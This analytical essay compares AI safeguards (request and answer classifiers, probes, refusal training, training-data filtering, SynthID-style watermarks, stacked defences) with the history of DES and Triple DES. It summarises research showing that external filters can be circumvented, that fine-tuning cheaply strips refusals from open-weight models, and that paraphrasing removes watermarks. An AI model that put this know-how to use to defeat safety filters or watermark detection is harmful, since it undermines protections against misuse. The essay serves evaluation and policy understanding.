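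Ball and colleagues show that there are models that no weak filter can protect. In 2025 they acknowledged that the model they constructed might behave in a contrived way. Whether a weak filter could protect Claude or Gemini remains open. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the proof when it took the result to cover every filter on every model.

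There are two good replies to the objection that the counterexample is artificial. First, a regulator who requires a filter without inspecting the model needs one that works for any model, and a single counterexample rules that out. Second, weaknesses that looked artificial on paper have caused real losses. In 2016, someone used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

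The theorem about requests also doesn't cover filters that check answers, but Ball and colleagues have a second theorem that does, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It matters only where harm is difficult to judge from the text, because a filter for obviously harmful answers is easy to build. Their example is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier for an expert to recognise, so the second theorem probably threatens weapons classifiers less than filters for subtler harms.

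### A structural flaw or a short key

The short key of DES was a choice, and the bureau could easily have avoided it. But if Ball and colleagues are right about real models, no amount of care in designing a small external filter would remove its weakness. Greg Gluch, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that they had asked whether people could align a model from outside without understanding how it works inside, and their answer was a firm no.

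Yet every cipher is open to exhaustive key search, which does no harm to AES because the search would take far too long. The theorem proves that a gap exists, but a user also needs to know how much work it takes to find the gap in a particular model. Bounties and red-teaming are still the only way to estimate that.

The main difference from DES is the cost of a stronger defence. Giving a filter as much computing as the model would roughly double the cost of every answer, whereas Anthropic's newest classifiers add 1 per cent. A developer could still choose to spend more, but each step towards a stronger filter is expensive, and nobody knows how much security it adds.

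A probe may avoid the problem. Ball and colleagues limit the conclusion they draw from the theorem to filters "external to the LLM internals", and a probe uses those internals directly. If the model has already interpreted a disguised request, the probe can use the result without repeating the computation, so the gap in computing power largely disappears. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and a probe is a small step towards joining the two.

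A probe can fall outside the theorem's assumptions and still be insecure, and nobody has proved a security guarantee for probes. The one in Anthropic's system is a weighted sum learned from examples, so it can fail on requests unlike those examples. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best version missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks, even though the people who devised them had not been trying to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Half of the final decision still comes from an external classifier, to which the theorem's assumptions may well apply.

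Each probe is also tied to one model. The weights in Anthropic's probe match the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models have different activations, so developers have to train a new probe for each new model, and a probe goes out of service with its model even if nobody ever breaks it.

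## Refusal training

Refusal training adjusts the same parameters that hold what a model knows, so every copy of the model includes the safeguard. This helps in a hosted model, which may still refuse a request that a classifier has missed, but with an open-weight model, attackers receive the parameters that contain the safeguard.

### What the training changes

Besides examples of refusals, developers train the model on ordinary requests paired with good answers, so that it stays useful. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the goal as a sum of two losses. A loss measures how far the model's answers are from the ones its developers want, and training lowers it:

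alignment loss = safety loss + capability loss

The safety loss falls as the model refuses more harmful requests, and the capability loss falls as it handles ordinary ones better. Neither loss rewards the model for forgetting chemistry. Forgetting would probably raise the capability loss, because the chemistry of nerve agents overlaps heavily with textbook chemistry. The easiest way to lower their sum is to keep the knowledge and change when the model uses it.

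Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), write that training of this kind usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place, and that a little more training on a related task brings them back.

The refusals have no separate component that a developer could strengthen later without retraining the model, and retraining does not change copies people have already downloaded.

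### How little it takes to remove refusals

The UK AI Security Institute noted that trained-in refusals are cheap to remove. It also found that its experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted models, and about as fast as hosted models from less careful companies.

Researchers often measure this kind of durability in training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer. Running that many steps on a model of moderate size costs almost nothing.

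People can also weaken refusals by accident. Companies routinely train open-weight models further on their own documents, and several studies have found that this can weaken safeguards even when the material is harmless. By contrast, a bank could encrypt any amount of data with DES without shortening its key.

### Defences meant to survive further training

Since refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful training. Zloczower and colleagues classified fifteen of these defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, as either anchoring or self-destruction. Most are anchoring defences, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. With self-destruction, the model can learn the behaviour but loses its general ability in the process, which makes it useless to the attacker.

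The fifteen defences differ a good deal in their details, but each relies on one or more of four ideas:

- keeping the model safe under any small change to its parameters or activations
- removing useful information from the activations that harmful requests produce
- simulating a short attack during training and preparing the model for it
- linking harmful and ordinary behaviour so that a gain in one damages the other

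Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to see what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied the same harmful training to defended and undefended models for 3,375 steps at three speeds, which gave 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they used an automated judge and 1,000 harmful requests to measure harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. They also gave each model 600 ordinary test questions to check whether it was still capable.

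Harmfulness rose from start to end in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the fastest training speed, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Results on the other models were more mixed, as these four runs at the fastest speed show.

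| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Share of ordinary questions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45% → 54% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57% → 50% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 46% → 26% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 43% → 38% |

CTRAP is a self-destruction defence, so the attack should have ruined the model. On Zephyr, the attack lowered general ability by seven percentage points, a loss most attackers would accept. VAA did much better. On Qwen3 it left the attacker with a model that scored about as well as guessing, and on Zephyr it kept harmfulness low throughout. But VAA also made Zephyr less accurate for honest users. Before any attack, the defended version answered 43 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the undefended version.

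Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of events. The defender must commit to a design before release, based on assumptions about the attacker, such as how far the parameters will move or how long the attack will last. The attacker then sees the finished model and chooses how long to train. Once training has carried the model beyond what the defender assumed, nothing enforces the protection. Preparing for a longer attack doesn't solve this, because the attacker can always train for longer than the defender planned for.

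This explanation is convincing, though the experiment does not test all of it. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, used a single set of harmful examples, and tested no defence that works mainly by removing information from activations. Their attack was also limited in length, so a longer one might have broken VAA on Zephyr. They cite 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues that expresses the main point: few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

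### Reasoning about a written policy

In ordinary refusal training, the model has to infer the rule from examples, so it may fail on a request that looks unlike any of them. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment is meant to fix this by teaching the model the text of a safety policy and training it to reason about which parts apply before it answers. The model might then refuse a disguised request for a poison after reasoning about what the answer would be used for.

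The UK AI Security Institute says its experts now need much longer to jailbreak some hosted models, partly because the models are trained to reason about a policy. But companies had also added classifiers and were finding and fixing jailbreaks faster, and the institute does not separate the effects. The reasoning probably helps, but these tests can't show how much.

Training a model to consult a policy is also unlikely to help much once the weights are public. This habit is stored in the same parameters as other refusals, and there is no obvious reason why it should survive further training better than they do.

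### Leaving the knowledge out

A more radical approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the total. A less strict version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

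The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of worrying biological knowledge, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, over ten times as many as the best defences added after training withstood. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid those other defences.

There was not much knowledge to remove, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the public version of the biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They used harder subsets of the questions to correct for this shortcut. But a leading model knows far more, and its developers would have to find and remove many more indirect sources of the same knowledge.

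The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when a model can find and combine dozens of papers, as current AI agents do. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

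Ten thousand steps is a lot only in comparison with earlier defences, which lasted for very few. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a rented high-end chip, or $50. They estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. That is not far from the $38 per DES key that Blaze and colleagues calculated less than two years before the first public break.

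### Filtering in models of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use these models, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training for safety reasons, and the team wanted to know how well this works.

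Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. Filtering worked as intended, and it worked better in larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins but 99 per cent as much on all others. They cite two other studies from 2026 that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

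Restoring the lost ability took less than half of one per cent as much data as the original training at every size. The table gives the computing required, in exaFLOPs (10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), on their test of how well a model predicts missing parts of viral proteins. It also gives the cost at their assumed price of $4 an hour per chip.

| Model size (parameters) | Computing to restore the ability | Approximate cost |
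|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The cost does rise with model size. Between the last two rows, the model becomes 4.6 times larger and the cost rises roughly in proportion, by three to six times. If that trend continued, restoring the ability in a model 1,000 times larger would cost between $47,000 and $79,000. This is a guess based on small, specialised models, each trained only once, but it suggests that filtering could become a real obstacle in very large models.

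These prices don't include the work of collecting the missing data. For viral proteins that work is small, because most of the sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model not trained on a family of viruses learned little about it from other families. They therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as filtering it. They measured how well models predict viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to translate that into a risk of harm.

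### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a form of data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot's engineers had noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the engineers traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

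Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model is still very capable at hacking.

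Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weak test of filtering, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than virology is, because a programmer who can find a flaw to fix it knows most of what an attacker needs.

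According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of what any AI can do in cyberattacks. That is a more modest aim than making the model harmless, and the cuts to its hacking ability may have achieved it. Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, so this one is useful even though the result is unimpressive.

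### A fixed protection without a key

Refusal training in an open-weight model shares an important weakness with DES. The developer sets the strength of the model's refusals before release, as the National Bureau of Standards set the length of the DES key, while attackers keep getting cheaper computing and better methods.

The rest of the DES history depends on a secret key. An attacker who knew the whole design still had to search for the key, and a wrong key gave no hint of the right one. A downloaded model has no such secret, because the user has its design and all its parameters. The user can also see the refusals weaken while training the model, and stop when it does what they want.

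The documents that a data filter removes are the closest thing to a key, since an attacker needs them to restore the missing knowledge. But they are the same for every model, the developer can't replace them if they leak, and many are already public. A hosted model's weights are secret, but they are more like a secret cipher design than a key. Replacing them means training the model again, and a single theft would expose the whole system.

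Refusals in an open-weight model start with almost no security margin, unlike DES, which started with a large one and lost it over twenty years. How long the refusals last therefore depends mainly on how soon someone chooses to remove them.

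## Watermarks in AI-generated content

Unlike the refusals in an open-weight model, a watermark depends on a secret key that its owner never has to hand over. The owner can publish the rest of the method, as the government did with DES. Several governments now require AI companies to mark their systems' output. Watermarking therefore resembles DES more closely than any other AI safeguard does, but people can remove a watermark without finding the key.

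### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token at a time, and tokens are simply called words here. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and software picks one of the likelier words partly at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a simple way to hide a signal in these choices:

1. A random number generator, set by the secret key and the preceding text, splits the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest.
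2. Software adds a fixed amount to the score of every favoured word, so the model uses these words more often.
3. The generator makes a new split for the next word, and so on to the end of the text.
4. A detector with the same key later repeats the splits and counts the favoured words.

A person writing without the key uses favoured words only as often as chance would produce them. The detector measures how far a text departs from chance, using a standard statistic that *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out in full:

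*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary favoured at each step, and *g* is the number of favoured words in the text. The top of the fraction is the excess of *g* over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation.

If a watermark favours half the vocabulary, a 200-word passage without the watermark would contain 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07.

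| Passage of 200 words | Favoured words | *z* | Flagged at a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human text | 100 | 0 | No |
| Watermarked text | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| The same text after rewording | 115 | 2.1 | No |

With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The reworded passage still contains more favoured words than most human writing, but too few to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch it but would also wrongly flag about 1 in 44 human passages, more than 700 times as many.

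A longer text would solve the problem without causing more false alarms. If 57.5 per cent of the words are favoured, as in the reworded passage, *z* reaches 4 at a little over 700 words. Whether a watermark has survived thus depends on the length of the text and on how many false accusations the detector's owner will accept. With DES, by contrast, an attacker either had the key or could read nothing.

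### How quickly editing weakens the signal

Each split depends on preceding words, so changing one word can also spoil the evidence from the words after it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, worked out the loss for an editor who replaces words at random, without knowing the key or changing the length of the text:

share of signal left = (1 − *e*)<sup>*h* + 1</sup>

In this formula *e* is the share of words replaced and *h* is the number of preceding words that set each split. The detector can't tell which words still carry the signal, so it has to count the spoiled ones too. The length of text needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the signal. With *h* = 4, a common setting, the formula gives:

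| Words replaced | Signal left | Text needed, compared with an unedited passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times as much |
| 20% | 33% | 9.3 times as much |
| 30% | 17% | 35 times as much |

In the worked example, rewording cut the excess of favoured words from 40 to 15. By this formula, that takes replacing about 18 per cent of the words, a fairly light edit. Real rewording also moves and deletes words, so the table is only a rough guide. Delbianco and colleagues point out that simply counting the surviving words makes a watermark look almost twice as tolerant of editing as it is.

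### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely used family of watermarks. Google has used the text version in its Gemini chatbot since 2024 and has released the code. SynthID-Text changes only the random choice among likely words, not the model's scores for them. The software draws several candidates for the next word and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding words (usually four) to assign each candidate a new 0 or 1. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. The detector recalculates these values for a finished text and averages them. The average is one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

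The signal is strongest where the model has a real choice of words. For a tournament with one round, the chance that the winning word has a 1 is

½ + (1 − *C*) ÷ 4

where *C* is the probability that two independent draws would produce the same word. With two equally likely words *C* is 0.5, and the winner has a 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases. With ten equally likely words the figure is 72.5 per cent. If only one word is possible, it is 50 per cent and the watermark disappears. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which there is nothing for a watermark to choose.

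In the setting that companies report using, the watermark does not change the probability of any single answer. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

Pictures need a different technique. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, describes an encoder that adds the mark to a finished picture and a decoder that finds it. The encoder works on the output of any image generator, so other companies can adopt it easily. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's SynthID partners. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID marks for its images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI also attaches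 signed metadata that records where a file came from. The metadata holds more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. The company adopted the watermark to comply with European law but applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. DES also spread well beyond the federal agencies the government wrote it for.

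### How often a detector finds the mark

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, left the answers unedited, and set the detector to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

| Marked text | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
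|---|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens | 39% detected | 39% detected |
| Prose, 400 tokens | 59% detected | 56% detected |

A *z* threshold of about 2.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This is far more lenient than a threshold of 4, but most of the 200-token passages still fell below it. Detection was close to guessing on computer code. Code leaves the model little choice, and 25 to 31 per cent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

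The test used a simple detector that averages the scores, while Google's code also includes a trained one that might do better. Google or Anthropic may also apply the watermark more strongly than the test did. Outsiders can't check, because neither company discloses its settings or has released matching answers with and without the watermark. These systems are much less open than DES was to its users.

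Deliberate rewriting makes watermarks even harder to detect. Nemecek and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that text watermarks mostly survive light edits, are substantially weakened by paraphrasing with a second model, and do not survive translation. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark.

There is less evidence on images. OpenAI says SynthID can survive changes, such as screenshots, that destroy metadata, but its announcement includes no detection rates. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no conclusive result when it finds no watermark, which is sensible because the image may have lost its watermark or come from another company's generator.

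### Why a determined person can remove any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether better engineering could make a watermark permanent. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the text or picture. They prove that no watermark is strong against an attacker who has two abilities:

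- judging whether an output is still good
- producing altered versions that often enough remain as good as the original

The reason is that a useful detector must leave nearly all unmarked writing unflagged, so for almost any marked essay there are many equally good essays that it would not flag. The two abilities are enough to get from the marked essay to one of those. This does not involve the key, so making the key longer would not help, whereas a longer key would have saved DES.

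Recognising a good essay is usually easier than writing one, so someone with these abilities may still be unable to write the essay without help. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. Their attack removed every watermark they tested, including three for text and others for models that handle images, with only minor loss of quality. Their study is older than the SynthID papers, but the proof covers any scheme that meets its conditions.

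Delbianco and colleagues reply that the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not make every watermark useless. Many people who pass off AI text as their own make no effort to disguise it. A student may paste in a chatbot's answer just before a deadline, and a spammer posting thousands of fake reviews has little time to rewrite each one. Even the weak detection rates above can expose someone who publishes a lot. If a detector catches 39 per cent of unedited 200-token posts and the results are independent, an account with ten such posts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one flag. An account with ten human posts has about a 10 per cent chance, so a single flag should never be enough to accuse anyone.

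This reply is persuasive only as long as removal takes some effort. A free one-click tool would let even the careless student remove the watermark, and people plainly want one. After Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements within a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

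A watermark is also weak evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a person's own writing can carry the mark after Claude has proofread or translated it. Text without a mark may come from a model that never adds one. In 2024, OpenAI explained why it was holding back a text watermark it had built. It was worried about false accusations on a large scale and about non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help with their writing. In October 2026, it announced that it was extending its marking work to text in the European Union to comply with the law.

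### One key for many readers

A watermark follows Kerckhoffs's rule better than a classifier does. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how hard it is for someone without the key even to confirm that a watermark is present. A published test failed to detect one in any of ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

A redesigned test found that the model's choice of words shifted with the preceding text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time. But the model had refused 44 per cent of the requests, in an uneven pattern, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. By November, Anthropic also listed the other two models as watermarked. Claude Sonnet 5 had risen from 0.12 to 0.47, with a pattern much like that of Fable 5.1, while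 Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift. Desyatirikov thinks the most likely explanation is a watermark whose keys several models share.

Sharing keys in this way would differ greatly from DES. A thief who stole one bank's DES key could read only that bank's messages, but a watermark key has to work for everyone who checks a text, so stealing it once would affect everything marked with it. The thief could add the mark to human writing, or test edits in private until the mark disappeared. Companies reduce this risk by keeping the key on their own servers and letting others submit text for checking. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

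Replacing a watermark key is also awkward, because text already in circulation keeps its old mark and detectors must still recognise it. As more companies build these detectors into their products, changing the scheme will become harder, much as banks found it hard to give up DES.

### What the laws require

DES became hard to replace partly because a federal standard specified one algorithm in full. The new laws on marking AI-generated content vary in how fully they specify a single technique.

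| Rule | Date | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | A result |
| EU code of practice | Published 10 June 2026, voluntary | Types of technique |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Mainly a result |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | A technique: visible labels and metadata |

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make generated audio, images, video and text machine-readable and detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. An amending law of July 2026 extended the deadline for systems already on the market by four months, to 2 December. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI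 Act* sets out a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and says that the duty does not cover source code. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered, but on the Commission's reading their poor results for code matter much less for compliance.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that companies that sign the code of practice must combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any text of more than 200 tokens. At that length, the open version of SynthID-Text missed 61 per cent of marked passages. The code acknowledges that reliability may be lower for text and lets companies restrict access to their text detectors for now.

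Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The code doesn't prescribe SynthID or any other algorithm. It allows a company to retire a detector only if the replacement is at least as capable and can still read the old marks. The code is to be reviewed at least every two years, while the US government reviewed DES every five.

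California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says it applies to services with more than one million monthly users. These services must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible, but the company chooses the method. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for marks that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The law names no formats, but in practice this requirement will favour whichever ones become standard.

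China goes furthest in prescribing a method. Its labelling measures require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. A mandatory national standard sets out the format. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and taking a screenshot removes the required metadata label.

A rule that requires a result rather than a particular method can stay in force after a watermark is broken. If someone broke SynthID, the European Parliament would not have to change Article 50, while the US government had to withdraw DES and issue a new standard. But such a rule is much harder to enforce. A laboratory could test whether a device computed DES correctly, whereas Article 50 sets no minimum detection rate, so nobody can tell from its text whether finding 39 per cent of marked passages is enough. Nemecek and colleagues add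 that there is no agreed test for measuring the rate and no accredited body to run one.

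## Triple DES and stacked safeguards

When the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a DES key in July 1998, the US government was still more than three years away from approving a replacement. Nobody could lengthen the key in a DES device, so the stopgap was Triple DES, which runs the same weakening cipher three times with different keys. AI developers similarly surround one model with several imperfect safeguards, and in both cases the layers protect less than their number suggests.

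### Encrypting three times

Triple DES encrypts each block with one key, decrypts the result with a second key and encrypts it again with a third. Decrypting with a different key scrambles the block further, so the middle step protects as well as another encryption would. The middle step is a decryption so that Triple DES devices can work with ordinary DES devices. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out, leaving a single DES encryption. A bank could therefore replace its equipment one branch at a time, because the new machines could still exchange messages with the old ones.

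NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) made triple DES the preferred algorithm for federal agencies, 15 months after the foundation's search. Agencies could keep single DES only in existing systems. NIST advised agencies buying equipment for those systems to choose triple-DES products where feasible and run them as single DES.

Three 56-bit keys add up to 168 bits, but triple DES gives only about 112 bits of protection. To see why, using just two keys, suppose a suitcase has two three-digit locks. A thief who can only tell when both are right may have to try a million combinations, but if each lock clicks open separately, 2,000 tries are enough.

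Double DES looks like the first suitcase but is nearly as weak as the second. An attacker who has a readable block and its doubly encrypted form can encrypt the readable block with every possible first key and store the results. The attacker then decrypts the doubly encrypted block once with every possible second key and looks for a match among the stored results. The correct pair of keys produces the same value in the middle, so cryptographers call this a meet-in-the-middle attack. Pommerening's *Bitblock Ciphers* notes that the idea had already worked against rotor machines, which encrypted messages before computers did.

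The two searches take 2<sup>56</sup> steps each, or 2<sup>57</sup> together, so the second key adds one bit of protection instead of 56. About 2<sup>48</sup> wrong pairs of keys also match by chance, but a second block of known text eliminates almost all of them. With three keys, the attacker has to search two layers on one side of the meeting point, which takes 2<sup>112</sup> steps.

| Times DES is applied | Total key length | Work to find the keys |
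|---|---|---|
| Once | 56 bits | 2<sup>56</sup> |
| Twice | 112 bits | About 2<sup>57</sup> |
| Three times | 168 bits | About 2<sup>112</sup> |

These figures count only computing. Storing 2<sup>56</sup> blocks takes 576 petabytes, so double DES would have been much harder to break in the 1990s than a cipher with a 57-bit key. But storage was getting cheaper too, and a standard for bank equipment had to last for decades.

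By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, 112 bits of protection would be adequate for commercial use until about 2055. But users could lose much of that protection by using two keys instead of three. In 1978 Walter Tuchman of IBM had proposed a two-key version, which uses the first key again for the third step. Merkle and Hellman (1981), in *On the security of multiple encryption*, described an attack on it that takes about 2<sup>56</sup> operations and as many words of memory, and concluded that the two-key version was not significantly stronger than double encryption. Their attack works only if the attacker can choose what the victim encrypts. NIST later rated the two-key version at 80 bits.

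Cryptographers could work all this out mathematically. *Security Amplification by Composition* (Aiello, Bellare and colleagues, 1998) analysed double and two-key triple encryption for an ideal cipher, meaning one with no weaknesses of its own. People who stack AI safeguards have no comparable theory.

### The block stayed at 64 bits

Triple DES works on 64 bits at a time, however many keys it uses, because each pass through DES turns one 64-bit block into another.

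Small blocks become a problem because encrypted blocks eventually repeat. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Similarly, a repeat among 2<sup>64</sup> possible blocks becomes likely after only about 2<sup>32</sup> of them, or 32 gigabytes of data. In the most common way of linking blocks together, a repeat reveals the difference between two readable blocks. An attacker who already knows one of them can then work out the other. For 2<sup>*d*</sup> blocks under one set of keys, the expected number of repeats is roughly:

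expected repeats = 2<sup>2*d* − 65</sup>

Cryptographers knew about this long before it caused trouble, and it is why AES has 128-bit blocks. The same limit for AES is 256 exabytes, about eight billion times as much data. But according to the abstract of *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, people had traditionally dismissed the threat as impractical because an attack leaked only a few secret bits per gigabyte and required some knowledge of the text.

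Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) showed in *Sweet32* that it was practical to recover a login cookie from a connection encrypted with triple DES. A login cookie is a small secret that a browser sends with every request to a website, and anyone who steals it can log in as the user. They expected the attack to need 785 gigabytes of traffic and 38 hours. In their test, it succeeded with 610 gigabytes, captured in 30.5 hours.

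To carry out the attack, someone has to watch the victim's traffic, run a script in the victim's browser and keep a single connection open for more than a day. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that about 0.6 per cent of secure connections to popular websites were vulnerable. The attack is much less of a threat to a cash machine. If each withdrawal sent one kilobyte, the machine would need more than 30 million withdrawals under one set of keys to reach 32 gigabytes.

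NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) nevertheless called it a serious vulnerability for many common uses and urged everyone to move to AES as soon as possible. NIST planned to cut the data allowed under one set of three keys from 2<sup>32</sup> blocks to 2<sup>20</sup>, or 8 megabytes. At that limit, the formula gives about a 1 in 34 million chance of a repeat. The limit works, but changing keys every 8 megabytes is a heavy burden for a website that sends video.

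Triple DES therefore fixed the weakness that brought down DES but left another in place. A fourth or fifth key would have made no difference to the Sweet32 attack, which does not depend on key length.

### When AI safeguards miss the same attacks

A hosted chatbot may have refusal training, a classifier for requests and another for answers. The usual argument for layering them is that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

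For two layers that see the same input and miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of attacks, independence gives a joint miss rate of *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. In general the rate is:

joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 5 per cent, the first term is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the square root is 0.0475.

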